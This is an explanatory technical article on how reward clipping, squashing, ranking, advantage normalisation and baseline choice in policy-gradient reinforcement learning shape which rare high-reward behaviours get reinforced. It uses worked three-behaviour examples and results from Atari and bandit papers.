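# How reward transformation and advantage normalisation affect which high-reward behaviours are reinforced

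## How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) use them after the main training on text. The score may come from checking that a program runs or that a mathematical answer is right, or from a separate reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

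Training code usually transforms the score before using it to update the model. It may cut the score off at a limit, compress it, subtract an average or divide by a measure of spread. Engineers use these steps mostly to keep training stable, but they also determine whether training favours a rare outcome with a very high score over a common one with a fairly high score. A rare high score may come from a real discovery or from a *reward hack*, a behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

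### Policy, rollout, reward

The system under training is a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the behaviour is an answer, which the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One sampled attempt is a *rollout*, and its numerical score is its *reward*. Many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses the same simplification to train models on answers that a verifier compares with an expert's. This makes the problem a *bandit*, in which each choice receives one reward and has no effect on later choices.

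A *policy gradient* method raises or lowers the probability of each sampled behaviour in proportion to a weight computed from its reward. The classic version is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it by a rule for each adjustable parameter of a network:

change in parameter = α × (r − b) × e

Here r is the reward and α is a small positive step size. The factor e, which Williams called the characteristic eligibility, is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled behaviour with respect to the parameter. It gives the direction to move the parameter to make that behaviour more likely. The *baseline*, b, is a reference value subtracted from the reward. The difference r − b is the *advantage*, which later methods often rescale. A rollout with a reward of 3 and a baseline of 5 has an advantage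 of −2, so the update makes it less likely even though its reward is positive.

Williams proved that these updates, averaged over everything the policy might sample, follow the gradient of expected reward if all parameters share one step size and the baseline does not depend on the sampled behaviour. In a language model, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Methods without a separate model to score each token give every token in the answer the same advantage, so the key idea in a long proof gets no more credit than the unnecessary text around it.

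### Frequency against magnitude

Williams's result concerns the average update, and an average weights each behaviour by how often it occurs. The effect is easiest to see in a *softmax* policy, which keeps an adjustable score, or *logit*, for each behaviour. The probability of behaviour a, written π(a), is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Suppose the policy samples x. REINFORCE changes the logit of x by α(r(x) − b)(1 − π(x)), and it changes the logit of every other behaviour a by −α(r(x) − b)π(a), in the opposite direction. Weight these changes by the probability of each possible x, add them up, and the baseline cancels:

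expected push on the logit of a = π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's mean reward and the step size is left out. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, built their analysis of bandits on this expression. A behaviour can earn a strong push by being common and slightly better than average, or by being rare and far better than average.

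Suppose a policy has three possible behaviours. A is the routine answer, with probability 0.90 and reward 1. B is a better answer, with probability 0.09 and reward 2. C is a much better but rare answer, with probability 0.01 and reward 20. The mean reward is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.28.

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Expected push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
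| A | 0.90 | 1 | −0.28 | −0.252 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | +0.72 | +0.065 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | +18.72 | +0.187 |

The update pushes C up about three times as hard as B, even though C occurs one-ninth as often, only because C's reward is so large. If that reward were less than about 8.7, B would get the stronger push, so anything that shrinks large rewards before the update can reverse the order.

How much probability a behaviour gains depends on its starting probability as well as the change in its logit. After one small step, C's probability grows faster than B's in proportion (by 0.41 times the step size, against 0.28), but B gains about six times as much in absolute terms because it started with a higher probability. Most of the probability that A loses in the early updates therefore goes to B, even though those updates favour C proportionally.

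Mei and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. Three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The best action has only a slightly higher reward than the second-best and is one-fifth as likely to be chosen, so the second-best action's logit initially increases more than four times as fast. The policy shifts towards the second-best action, the best action loses probability along the way, and the algorithm needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. If the two better actions swap starting probabilities, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates.

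Mei and colleagues proved that the policy eventually reaches the best action. Their bound on the remaining shortfall after t updates is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has. If c is ten times smaller, the bound is a hundred times looser. The proof also assumes the exact gradient, which includes every action, however rare, at every step. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute that gradient.

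### What the policy never samples

A training run uses samples instead. It often draws a *group* of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. A group of 16 contains C with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. In 19% of groups, all 16 rollouts are A, so every reward equals the mean and the policy does not change. The remaining groups, about 67%, contain B but not C, and the update favours B over A.

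In a group without C, the logit of C does not change. Its probability may still change, because the three probabilities must sum to one, but the 20 points that C would have earned do not affect the update. Later changes to the rewards cannot reinforce a behaviour that the policy never produced.

When C is sampled, the update is large. In a group with fourteen As, one B and one C, the mean reward is 2.25 and C's advantage is 17.75. This raises C's logit by about 1.1, roughly six times the expected value of +0.187 in the table. B's reward of 2 is now below the mean, so B gets a small push down. The expected value for C averages over many groups that leave its logit unchanged and a few that raise it sharply.

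Real training runs have the same problem wherever success is rare. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a task in which an untrained policy succeeds on about 0.4% of attempts, so most groups of 32 contain no success (about 88% of them, by the same arithmetic). The *pass rate* is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt succeeds. When it is just above zero, the whole gradient depends on the one or two rollouts that happened to succeed, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out, and the gradient estimate is at its noisiest.

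The problem can get worse as training goes on. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) reports a run in which the policy chose software tools for genomics questions. The share of groups in which every rollout earned the same reward rose from 66.9% to 80.0% as the policy concentrated on fewer choices. Questions that the policy was getting wrong accounted for 54% of the probability of such a group.

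Larger groups catch more rare behaviour, but the relation between group size and harm is less simple than that suggests. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, looked at rewards that mark each answer only as right or wrong. They asked how often a group changes the policy while missing some rare kind of correct answer. With an overall pass rate p, a probability τ for the rare kind and G rollouts, the chance is

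(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

If B and C count as correct and A as wrong, then p is 0.10 and τ is 0.01. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no C is 16% for a group of 2, about 67% for 16, 69% for 32, 52% for 64 and 8% for 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include C. Groups of intermediate size, which are the practical ones, often produce updates that reinforce only B.

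Plyusov and colleagues then simulated a softmax policy over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them, and most of the other correct actions became less likely. They warn against applying the exact boundaries of this intermediate range to language models, which seems right, since the boundaries depend on the starting distribution. Their language-model runs showed a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Groups of 8 gave better accuracy than groups of 2 when the model had one attempt, but worse results when it had 256 attempts and needed only one success.

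### From raw reward to update

Once the policy has produced a rare, high-scoring rollout, its influence depends on the arithmetic between the score and the parameters. The usual order of operations is this:

1. Transform the reward, for instance by clipping it to a fixed range or passing it through a function that compresses large values.
2. Subtract a baseline, which turns the reward into an advantage.
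3. Rescale the advantage, usually by dividing it by a standard deviation.
4. Limit how far the resulting update can move the policy.

Not every method uses all four operations. Their order matters because each one works on the output of the one before it. For example, a ceiling on C's reward also lowers the mean with which A's and B's rewards are compared.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics, has become a standard way to do the middle two steps. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

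A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a group with identical rewards does not cause a division by zero. The method's appeal was partly its cost. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns its baseline with a second model, typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO gets one from the group for nothing. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, large enough to include a behaviour as rare as C about 47% of the time.

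For the last step, GRPO uses *ratio clipping*, which comes from PPO. Training code divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Ratio clipping is unrelated to reward clipping. *OR Else* (2026) treats how advantages are computed and how the update is bounded as separable choices.

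Clipping can still limit how much one batch reinforces a rare behaviour. Suppose the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a common setting, and treat C as a single action. Once C's probability has risen from 0.010 to 0.012, the objective gives no further incentive to raise it on that batch, whether its advantage was 2 or 18. This happens only when the training code takes several steps on the same rollouts. With a single step per batch, the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping never activates, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his book. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling.

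Many methods also use a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. PPO for language models normally subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the baseline and any rescaling apply to it too. GRPO instead adds it to the training objective as a separate term, so it does not change the advantages.

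## Clipping and squashing rewards

*Reward clipping* replaces every reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. *Reward squashing* passes every reward through an increasing function that compresses large values, such as a square root or a logarithm.

### Why training code limits rewards

REINFORCE scales each update by the reward times the step size. A step size that works when rewards are near 1 produces updates a thousand times larger when rewards are near 1,000, and updates that large can undo what a neural network has learned. Researchers can adjust the step size by hand for a single task, but not when they want one program to learn many tasks with the same settings.

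The standard test was a collection of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one network design and one learning rate for seven of these games. During training, it set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the error signal, so the same learning rate could work for all seven games. The paper still evaluated the agents on the real scores, and acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

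The deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the total future reward that follows each action, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. It is not a policy gradient method, but clipping removes the same information for DQN as for policy gradient methods, because it changes the rewards before any learning rule uses them.

Large rewards cause extra trouble in a deep network that predicts values. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that doubling the numbers a network must predict roughly quadruples the updates to its lower layers. Across 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, which is too wide a range for any single step size, and by almost four with it.

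Clipping is still common. The experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) clip Atari rewards to −1, 0 or +1 for training and report the raw game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that clipping makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 identical, even if they come from very different situations in the game. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins knocked down and training clips it at 1, any policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal under the clipped reward.

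### The three behaviours again

The example from the previous section had a routine answer A (probability 0.90, reward 1), a better answer B (0.09, reward 2) and a rare, much better answer C (0.01, reward 20). The table gives the expected push on each logit under several transforms. The last column shows the reward C would need to get as strong a push as B.

| Transform | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Reward C needs to match B |
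|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.252 | +0.065 | +0.187 | 8.7 |
| Square root | −0.065 | +0.031 | +0.034 | 17.4 |
| log(1 + r) | −0.054 | +0.031 | +0.023 | 44 |
| Clip at 2 | −0.090 | +0.081 | +0.009 | No reward is enough |
| Clip at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reward is enough |

With the square root, C still gets a slightly stronger push than B, but with the logarithm it gets a weaker one. Clipping at 2 gives B and C the same reward, so B gets nine times the push because it is nine times as common. B also gets a stronger push than it did with no transform, because cutting C's reward from 20 to 2 lowers the mean that B's reward is compared with. Clipping at 1 makes all three rewards equal, so the policy stops learning.

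The same thing happens within a single group. In the earlier group of fourteen As, one B and one C, the raw advantages were 17.75 for C and −0.25 for B. Clipping rewards at 2 makes both advantages 0.875. The update to C's logit is then about twenty times smaller, and B's logit goes up instead of down.

In return, clipping makes training steadier. A clip at 2 reduces the variance of the reward under this policy fortyfold, from 3.62 to 0.09. It also lowers the mean reward from 1.28 to 1.10, entirely because C's reward is clipped.

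In this example each behaviour has a fixed reward and each training episode consists of one choice, so a strictly increasing transform cannot change which behaviour is best. C has the highest reward before and after a square root or a logarithm, so training with the exact gradient still ends at C. The transform changes only the path and speed of training. The square root shrinks the gap between C and B from 18 points to 3.1, and the logarithm shrinks it to 1.9.

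Clipping is not strictly increasing, because it gives all rewards beyond its limit the same value. With a clip at 2, B and C tie for best, and training reinforces each in proportion to its probability, so the more common one's lead keeps growing. If training follows the exact gradient from these starting probabilities, B ends up with all the probability and C with none, only because B was more common at the start.

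### When the outcome is random

Compression has a different effect when the same behaviour earns different rewards on different attempts. Suppose one behaviour always earns 1, and another earns 10 on 20% of attempts and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the sure reward. After a transform f, a policy gradient method maximises the average of f(r) instead of the average of r, and the order reverses:

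| Transform | Sure reward of 1 | 20% chance of 10 | Prize at which the gamble draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.63 | 25 |
| log(1 + r) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 31 |
| Clip at 1 | 1 | 0.2 | No prize is enough |

Here the transform changes which behaviour is best, so more training makes the policy more certain of the wrong one.

Economists use the same arithmetic to describe attitudes to risk. In expected-utility theory, a person who gets satisfaction f(r) from an amount r chooses the option with the highest average f(r). If each extra unit adds less than the one before, f is *concave* and the person is averse to risk. *Jensen's inequality* states the general result. For any concave f and any random reward R,

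average of f(R) ≤ f(average of R)

For a strictly concave f, such as a square root or a logarithm, the two sides are equal only if R does not vary. A concave transform therefore gives a lower value to every uncertain behaviour than to a certain one with the same mean reward. The gamble in the example is equivalent to a sure reward of 0.4 under the square root and 0.62 under the logarithm. A convex transform, such as an exponential, favours gambles over certain rewards with the same mean.

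How strongly log(1 + r) penalises risk depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the example is divided by 100, the sure option scores 0.0100 and the gamble 0.0191, so the gamble wins again. For small rewards, log(1 + r) is almost equal to r and compresses very little, so anyone using it needs to know the typical size of the rewards to predict its effect. A square root gives the same ranking in any units.

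This problem also affects language models, even when the grader always gives the same answer the same score. A model often settles on an approach in its first few sentences, and the score of that approach depends on how the rest of the sampled answer turns out. The update to those early tokens depends on the average transformed score over the possible continuations. Compressing rewards therefore favours approaches that reliably do fairly well over approaches that usually fail and occasionally do brilliantly.

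### Rewards that add up over a long task

Atari training code clips each reward in a game separately before adding them up. If every reward is at least 1, the clipped total is the number of rewards. The agent then learns to maximise how often it scores instead of how many points it earns.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Suppose an agent has time to eat either five pellets, for 125 points, or one 1,600-point ghost. With each reward clipped to 1, the pellets are worth 5 in total and the ghost 1. With log(1 + r) applied to each reward, the pellets are worth 16.3 and the ghost 7.4. With a square root, they are worth 25 and 40, so the ghost is still worth more, but only 1.6 times as much as the pellets instead of 12.8 times.

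The best choice changes in this example even though nothing is random and the logarithm is strictly increasing. This happens because the rewards are transformed before they are added, and a concave function that starts at zero produces a larger total for many small rewards than for one large reward with the same original sum. Transforming only the final score would preserve the ranking of the choices. For language models, this matters when an agent earns rewards over several turns, or when developers transform several component scores and then add them.

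### PopArt and the evidence from Atari

van Hasselt and colleagues wanted the stability of clipping without the change of goal. Their method, PopArt, works on the network that predicts future reward. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on (value − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer's weights so that predictions in the original units stay exactly as they were. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Because the rescaling is linear, it preserves the ranking of sure rewards and gambles alike.

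The method also limits the absolute size of normalised values. If each new value has weight β in the running statistics, the limit is √((1 − β)/β), however large the raw value. With β = 0.0001, this is about 100.

A small experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of rare, very large values. A network learned to convert binary codes into whole numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent worked best with a small step size, which limited the disruption from each large answer but meant the network learned very little from the examples in between. PopArt worked best with a step size ten times larger.

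On the Atari games, the researchers added PopArt to Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and removed the clipping of rewards and prediction errors. It did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of 57 games. The median difference, on a scale where 100% is the gap between random play and a human tester, was only +0.4%, and the mean difference was +34%. Individual games changed far more than these averages suggest:

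| Game | Score with clipping | Score with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

The scores with clipping come from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences are not small. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike. Neither agent scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

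In the game Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned from the true rewards but scored lower than the agent trained on clipped rewards. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Both agents effectively looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping happened to compensate for that short horizon, more because of how this game works than because clipping is a better method.

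Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a closer test for policy gradients. Their actor-critic agent updated its policy by policy gradient and took its baseline from a learned value function. The full agent replaced several hand-set choices with adaptive ones, including PopArt in place of clipping. They compared it on 57 games with an agent that differed only in clipping rewards and another that learned from raw rewards. The raw-reward agent did very poorly, even though its optimiser and a limit on gradient size should have given it some protection. The clipped agent did best overall by a significant margin, but the PopArt agent scored much higher on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies.

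Their explanation is that reward frequency is a good proxy for the score in many Atari games. They also suspect that clipping changes exploration and risk-taking, which fits the arithmetic above, but they did not test this.

The same study then tested two agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. The fully adaptive agent did much better than one with all the usual Atari settings. However, rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at ±1 leaves them unchanged, and the agents also differed in how they discounted rewards, repeated actions and processed observations. The result therefore supports adaptive settings in general but doesn't show how discarding large rewards affects learning.

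Sullivan and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO. They added stabilising techniques from another system, DreamerV3, and trained on all 57 games with and without reward clipping. The techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped, but recovered most of the performance that plain PPO lost without clipping. Performance was still slightly below that of PPO with clipped rewards. The most useful addition by far was a logarithmic transform of the value predictions.

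The Atari evidence therefore favours clipping over raw rewards when one set of hyperparameters has to serve many tasks. The case for clipping over adaptive rescaling is weaker because it depends on games in which agents that score often usually score highly too, which isn't true of a task that requires one rare, excellent result.

A limit can also be applied later, to the advantage. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) divides advantages by a running estimate of their spread, then clips them to between −1 and 1 before using them to build the policy's target. On two Atari games, multiplying the advantages by anything from 0.001 to 1,000 barely affected learning with the clip, whereas performance without it fell quickly once the factor reached 100. Clipping the advantage does less lasting harm to a rare success than clipping the raw reward, which removes the distinction between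 B and C for the whole of training. B's and C's advantages may both hit the limit early on, but as the policy shifts towards B, the mean reward rises and B's advantage shrinks towards zero. C's advantage stays large, so the distinction returns.

### Compressing predictions instead of rewards

Some methods compress the values that a value network learns to predict, then undo the compression before using them. This affects the objective differently from reward squashing, although the two look similar in code.

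Pohlen and colleagues did this for a relative of DQN. Such a network learns by *bootstrapping*: its target for one step is the reward just received plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. They replaced the target with

h(reward + discount × h⁻¹(prediction for the next step))

where h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z, and h⁻¹ reverses it. The reward enters in its original units, and the addition takes place in those units too. Only the number that the network stores is compressed. Five pellets and a ghost therefore keep their true totals of 125 and 1,600, and the larger total stays larger after compression.

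"Observe and Look Further" proves that if the game is deterministic and the transform h is strictly increasing, the method converges to h applied to the true optimal values, so the best action is unchanged. The paper's agent exceeded an average human's performance on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from human demonstrations and used a second new stabilising technique, so the result does not show how much the transform contributed.

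The proof does not cover random outcomes, because the network averages compressed targets and Jensen's inequality applies again. The function h compresses rewards mildly enough that a 20% chance of 10 still has a higher compressed value than a sure 1, at 0.483 against 0.424. If the chance falls to 15%, the gamble is still worth more on average, at 1.5, but its compressed value drops to 0.362, below that of the sure reward.

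DreamerV3, a system that learns partly from imagined experience, offers a way around this. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × log(|x| + 1)

and its inverse, symexp. In the simplest version, a network predicts symlog(x) with a squared error, and the code applies symexp to read the prediction out. For the 20% chance of 10, that network learns the average logarithm, 0.48, and the readout is 0.62 instead of 2.

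Hafner and colleagues use a different scheme for rewards and returns, which may be random. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. The compression affects only the placement of these values, which are spaced exponentially to cover a huge range. The network's prediction is the average of the values in their original units, weighted by the probabilities. A network that has learned the right probabilities gives the correct average of 2, and the size of its gradients does not depend on the size of the values.

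DreamerV3's policy update also works in the original units. It divides advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only if that range exceeds 1. In the A/B/C example, those percentiles are 1 and 2, so the divisor is 1. C is too rare to affect the percentiles, so it keeps its full advantage of 18.72.

### The statistical case for truncation

Bandit theory gives a reason to ignore very large rewards that doesn't depend on neural networks. A learner choosing between options has to estimate each option's mean reward from samples. If the rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning extremely large values are rare but not negligible, the ordinary average is unreliable because one huge observation can distort it for a long time.

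Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study several more robust estimates. The simplest is a *truncated mean*, which counts any observation beyond a threshold as zero. They assume that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most some known number u, where X is the reward and ε lies between 0 and 1. For ε = 1 this requires only a finite variance, and smaller values of ε allow heavier tails. The threshold for the t-th observation is

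(u × t / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε))

where δ is the acceptable chance of error. After n observations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truncated mean exceeds the true mean μ by no more than

4 × u^(1/(1+ε)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

*Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) states the same bound for errors in both directions. With ε = 1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for well-behaved rewards. The constants can be improved, and *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) obtains tighter intervals by slightly changing the estimate.

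The proof divides the error into bias and random error. The bias is the average contribution of the observations that truncation discards, and it is at most u/B^ε for a threshold B. The random error comes from the observations that remain, and it grows with B. Raising the threshold therefore makes the estimate less biased but noisier. The formula raises the threshold at a rate that makes both errors shrink.

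For example, an option that gives a reward of 100 on 1% of attempts and 0 otherwise has a mean reward of 1, and its u is 100 for ε = 1. With δ at 1%, the threshold stays below 100 for the first 460 observations, so the estimate omits any reward of 100 in that period and includes every one after it. By 10,000 observations, these omissions lower the expected estimate only from 1 to about 0.95. If the learner instead clipped every reward at 10, the estimate would converge to 0.1.

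The theory does not justify a fixed clip, because a fixed clip's bias never goes away. The theory's algorithm also protects rare successes by adding a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimate and picking the option with the highest sum. An option can therefore get more trials even if its estimate leaves out its wins. A policy gradient method with clipped rewards has no such margin, and it makes a behaviour less likely as soon as the clipped reward falls below the baseline.

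Like reward clipping, the truncated mean uses a threshold centred on zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which option the algorithm chooses. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem with a *median of means*, which divides the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

They also proved that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. In their hardest case, two options give the same large reward and differ only in how often they give it. With ε = 1 and a difference in means of 0.1, one option gives a reward of 5 on 4% of attempts and the other gives it on 2%. With ε = 0.5 and the same difference in means, the reward is 25 and the chances are 0.8% and 0.4%. The minimum reward lost while learning which option is better is ten times higher in the second case. No transform can remove that loss, because the only way to tell the options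 apart is by how often the reward appears.

### Keeping only the order

The most extreme form of compression replaces each reward with its rank. Evolution strategies often do this. They try random changes to a model's parameters, score each changed version and move the parameters towards those that scored well. Ranking the scores stops one exceptional result from dominating the update.

The same idea works on a group of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the weights are evenly spaced from −0.5 for the worst to +0.5 for the best, and tied rollouts each get the average of their weights. In the group with fourteen As, one B and one C, C gets 0.50, B gets 0.43 and each A gets −0.07. These weights are the same whether C's reward is 3 or 3 million. Across the whole policy, the expected push on B is about eight times the push on C, close to the ratio when rewards are clipped at 2.

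However, ranking still places C above B, unlike clipping at 2. As the policy shifts towards B, B's rank falls to the middle of the group and B is reinforced less and less, while C still gets close to the maximum weight whenever it appears. With deterministic rewards, ranking delays the shift towards C but does not remove the incentive for it.

When rewards are random, a behaviour that always earns 1 outranks a gamble with a 20% chance of a prize, and nothing otherwise, in four comparisons out of five. Ranking the two therefore favours the sure reward however large the prize is. Squashing favours the gamble once the prize exceeds 25 for the square root, or 31 for the logarithm log(1 + r).

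## Choosing the baseline

After any clipping or squashing, training code subtracts a baseline from the reward. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can determine which behaviour becomes most common in an actual run.

### Why the average stays the same

Suppose the baseline b does not depend on which behaviour the policy samples. Its contribution to the average update is the sum of π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) over all behaviours a, where ∇ means the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), the sum simplifies:

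Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The last step works because probabilities add up to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. Every such baseline therefore gives the same average update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond variance reduction* that, for this reason, most research has treated baselines as a way to make updates less noisy.

A group mean breaks the condition slightly, because it includes the reward of the rollout it is compared with. The effect is harmless:

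r_i − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − mean of the other rollouts)

The mean reward of the other rollouts does not depend on rollout i, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by one-sixteenth in a group of 16. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the next section covers.

### Low baselines reinforce whatever is common

The update from a single sample depends heavily on the baseline. In the running example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 1, 2 and 20. The table shows how one sample changes C's logit relative to A's, in multiples of the step size.

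| Sampled behaviour | Chance | Baseline of 0 | Baseline of 1.28 (the mean reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −0.110 | +0.031 |
| B | 9% | +1.780 | +0.641 |
| C | 1% | +37.8 | +35.4 |
| Average | | +0.439 | +0.439 |

With a baseline of 0, every A counts as a success, so nine updates in ten favour A over C. The average update still favours C, but only because of a huge update once in a hundred samples. If that sample comes late, C may become so unlikely that the policy never produces it. With the mean reward as the baseline, each A makes A slightly less likely and C more likely, even before C first appears.

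A low baseline gives most samples a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, most samples have a negative advantage, which pushes the policy towards other actions.

They studied this mainly with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. For a softmax policy, it adds α × (r(a) − b)/π(a) to the logit of the sampled action and leaves the other logits unchanged. Their simplest test had two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The worse action then has an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces it every time the policy picks it. Over 100 runs of 200 steps each, the policy ended on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes.

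These runs can stay stuck forever. Each time the policy picks the worse action, that action's logit rises by at least α, so the probability of picking the better one falls roughly exponentially. If that probability starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of never picking the better action again is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because sampling either action then raises the better action's probability.

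### When less noise makes things worse

The failure with a baseline of −1 could be due to noise, since a baseline that far from the rewards also makes the updates more variable. To separate the two effects, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give updates of equal variance. This variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some value b*, so it is the same at b* + ½ and b* − ½.

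The experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and initial probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. All 15 natural-gradient runs reached the best action with a baseline higher than b*, the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. With a lower baseline, some runs ended on the second-best action. More surprisingly, some runs also ended there with b* itself. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline, every run moved towards the best action, although sometimes slowly.

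By Theorem 1 in their paper, there is a three-action bandit in which natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal policy with the minimum-variance baseline, but converges to the optimal policy with probability 1 with a different, higher-variance baseline.

The proof uses the same three rewards and a policy that starts with equal probabilities for all three actions. The minimum-variance baseline is then about 0.57, so the second-best action has an advantage of about 0.13 and the update reinforces it. As that action becomes more common, the baseline falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the advantage grows. The policy may therefore pick the second-best action forever, as in the two-action case.

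Chung and colleagues call a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, such as 0.85 here, a *gap baseline*. Only the best action then has a positive advantage, and sampling either of the others lowers the sampled action's logit, so the best action gains probability at every step, whichever action the policy samples. For natural policy gradient, the sign of each advantage can therefore matter more than the noise.

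The theorem depends on the division by π(a), which keeps the steps large even when the policy is almost certain. The ordinary policy gradient instead multiplies the advantage by 1 − π(a), so its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. For two actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient converges to the better one with any bounded baseline if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They did not have a proof for three actions. In their experiments, some ordinary-gradient runs with the lower baseline had not reached the best action by the end of training. When the two worse actions each started with a probability of almost 49%, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed.

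The pattern was weaker in a task with many steps, where an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 or 0.6, to reach one worth 1. With the natural gradient and higher baselines, the agent's behaviour stayed varied for longer and it earned more reward. With the lowest baseline, it could not reach any goal. With the ordinary gradient, raising or lowering the baseline by equal amounts made little difference until the researchers scaled these changes to the size of the advantages. The agent's behaviour was then more varied with the higher baseline, but it earned less. A higher baseline therefore does not guarantee a better result, and a very high one adds a lot of noise.

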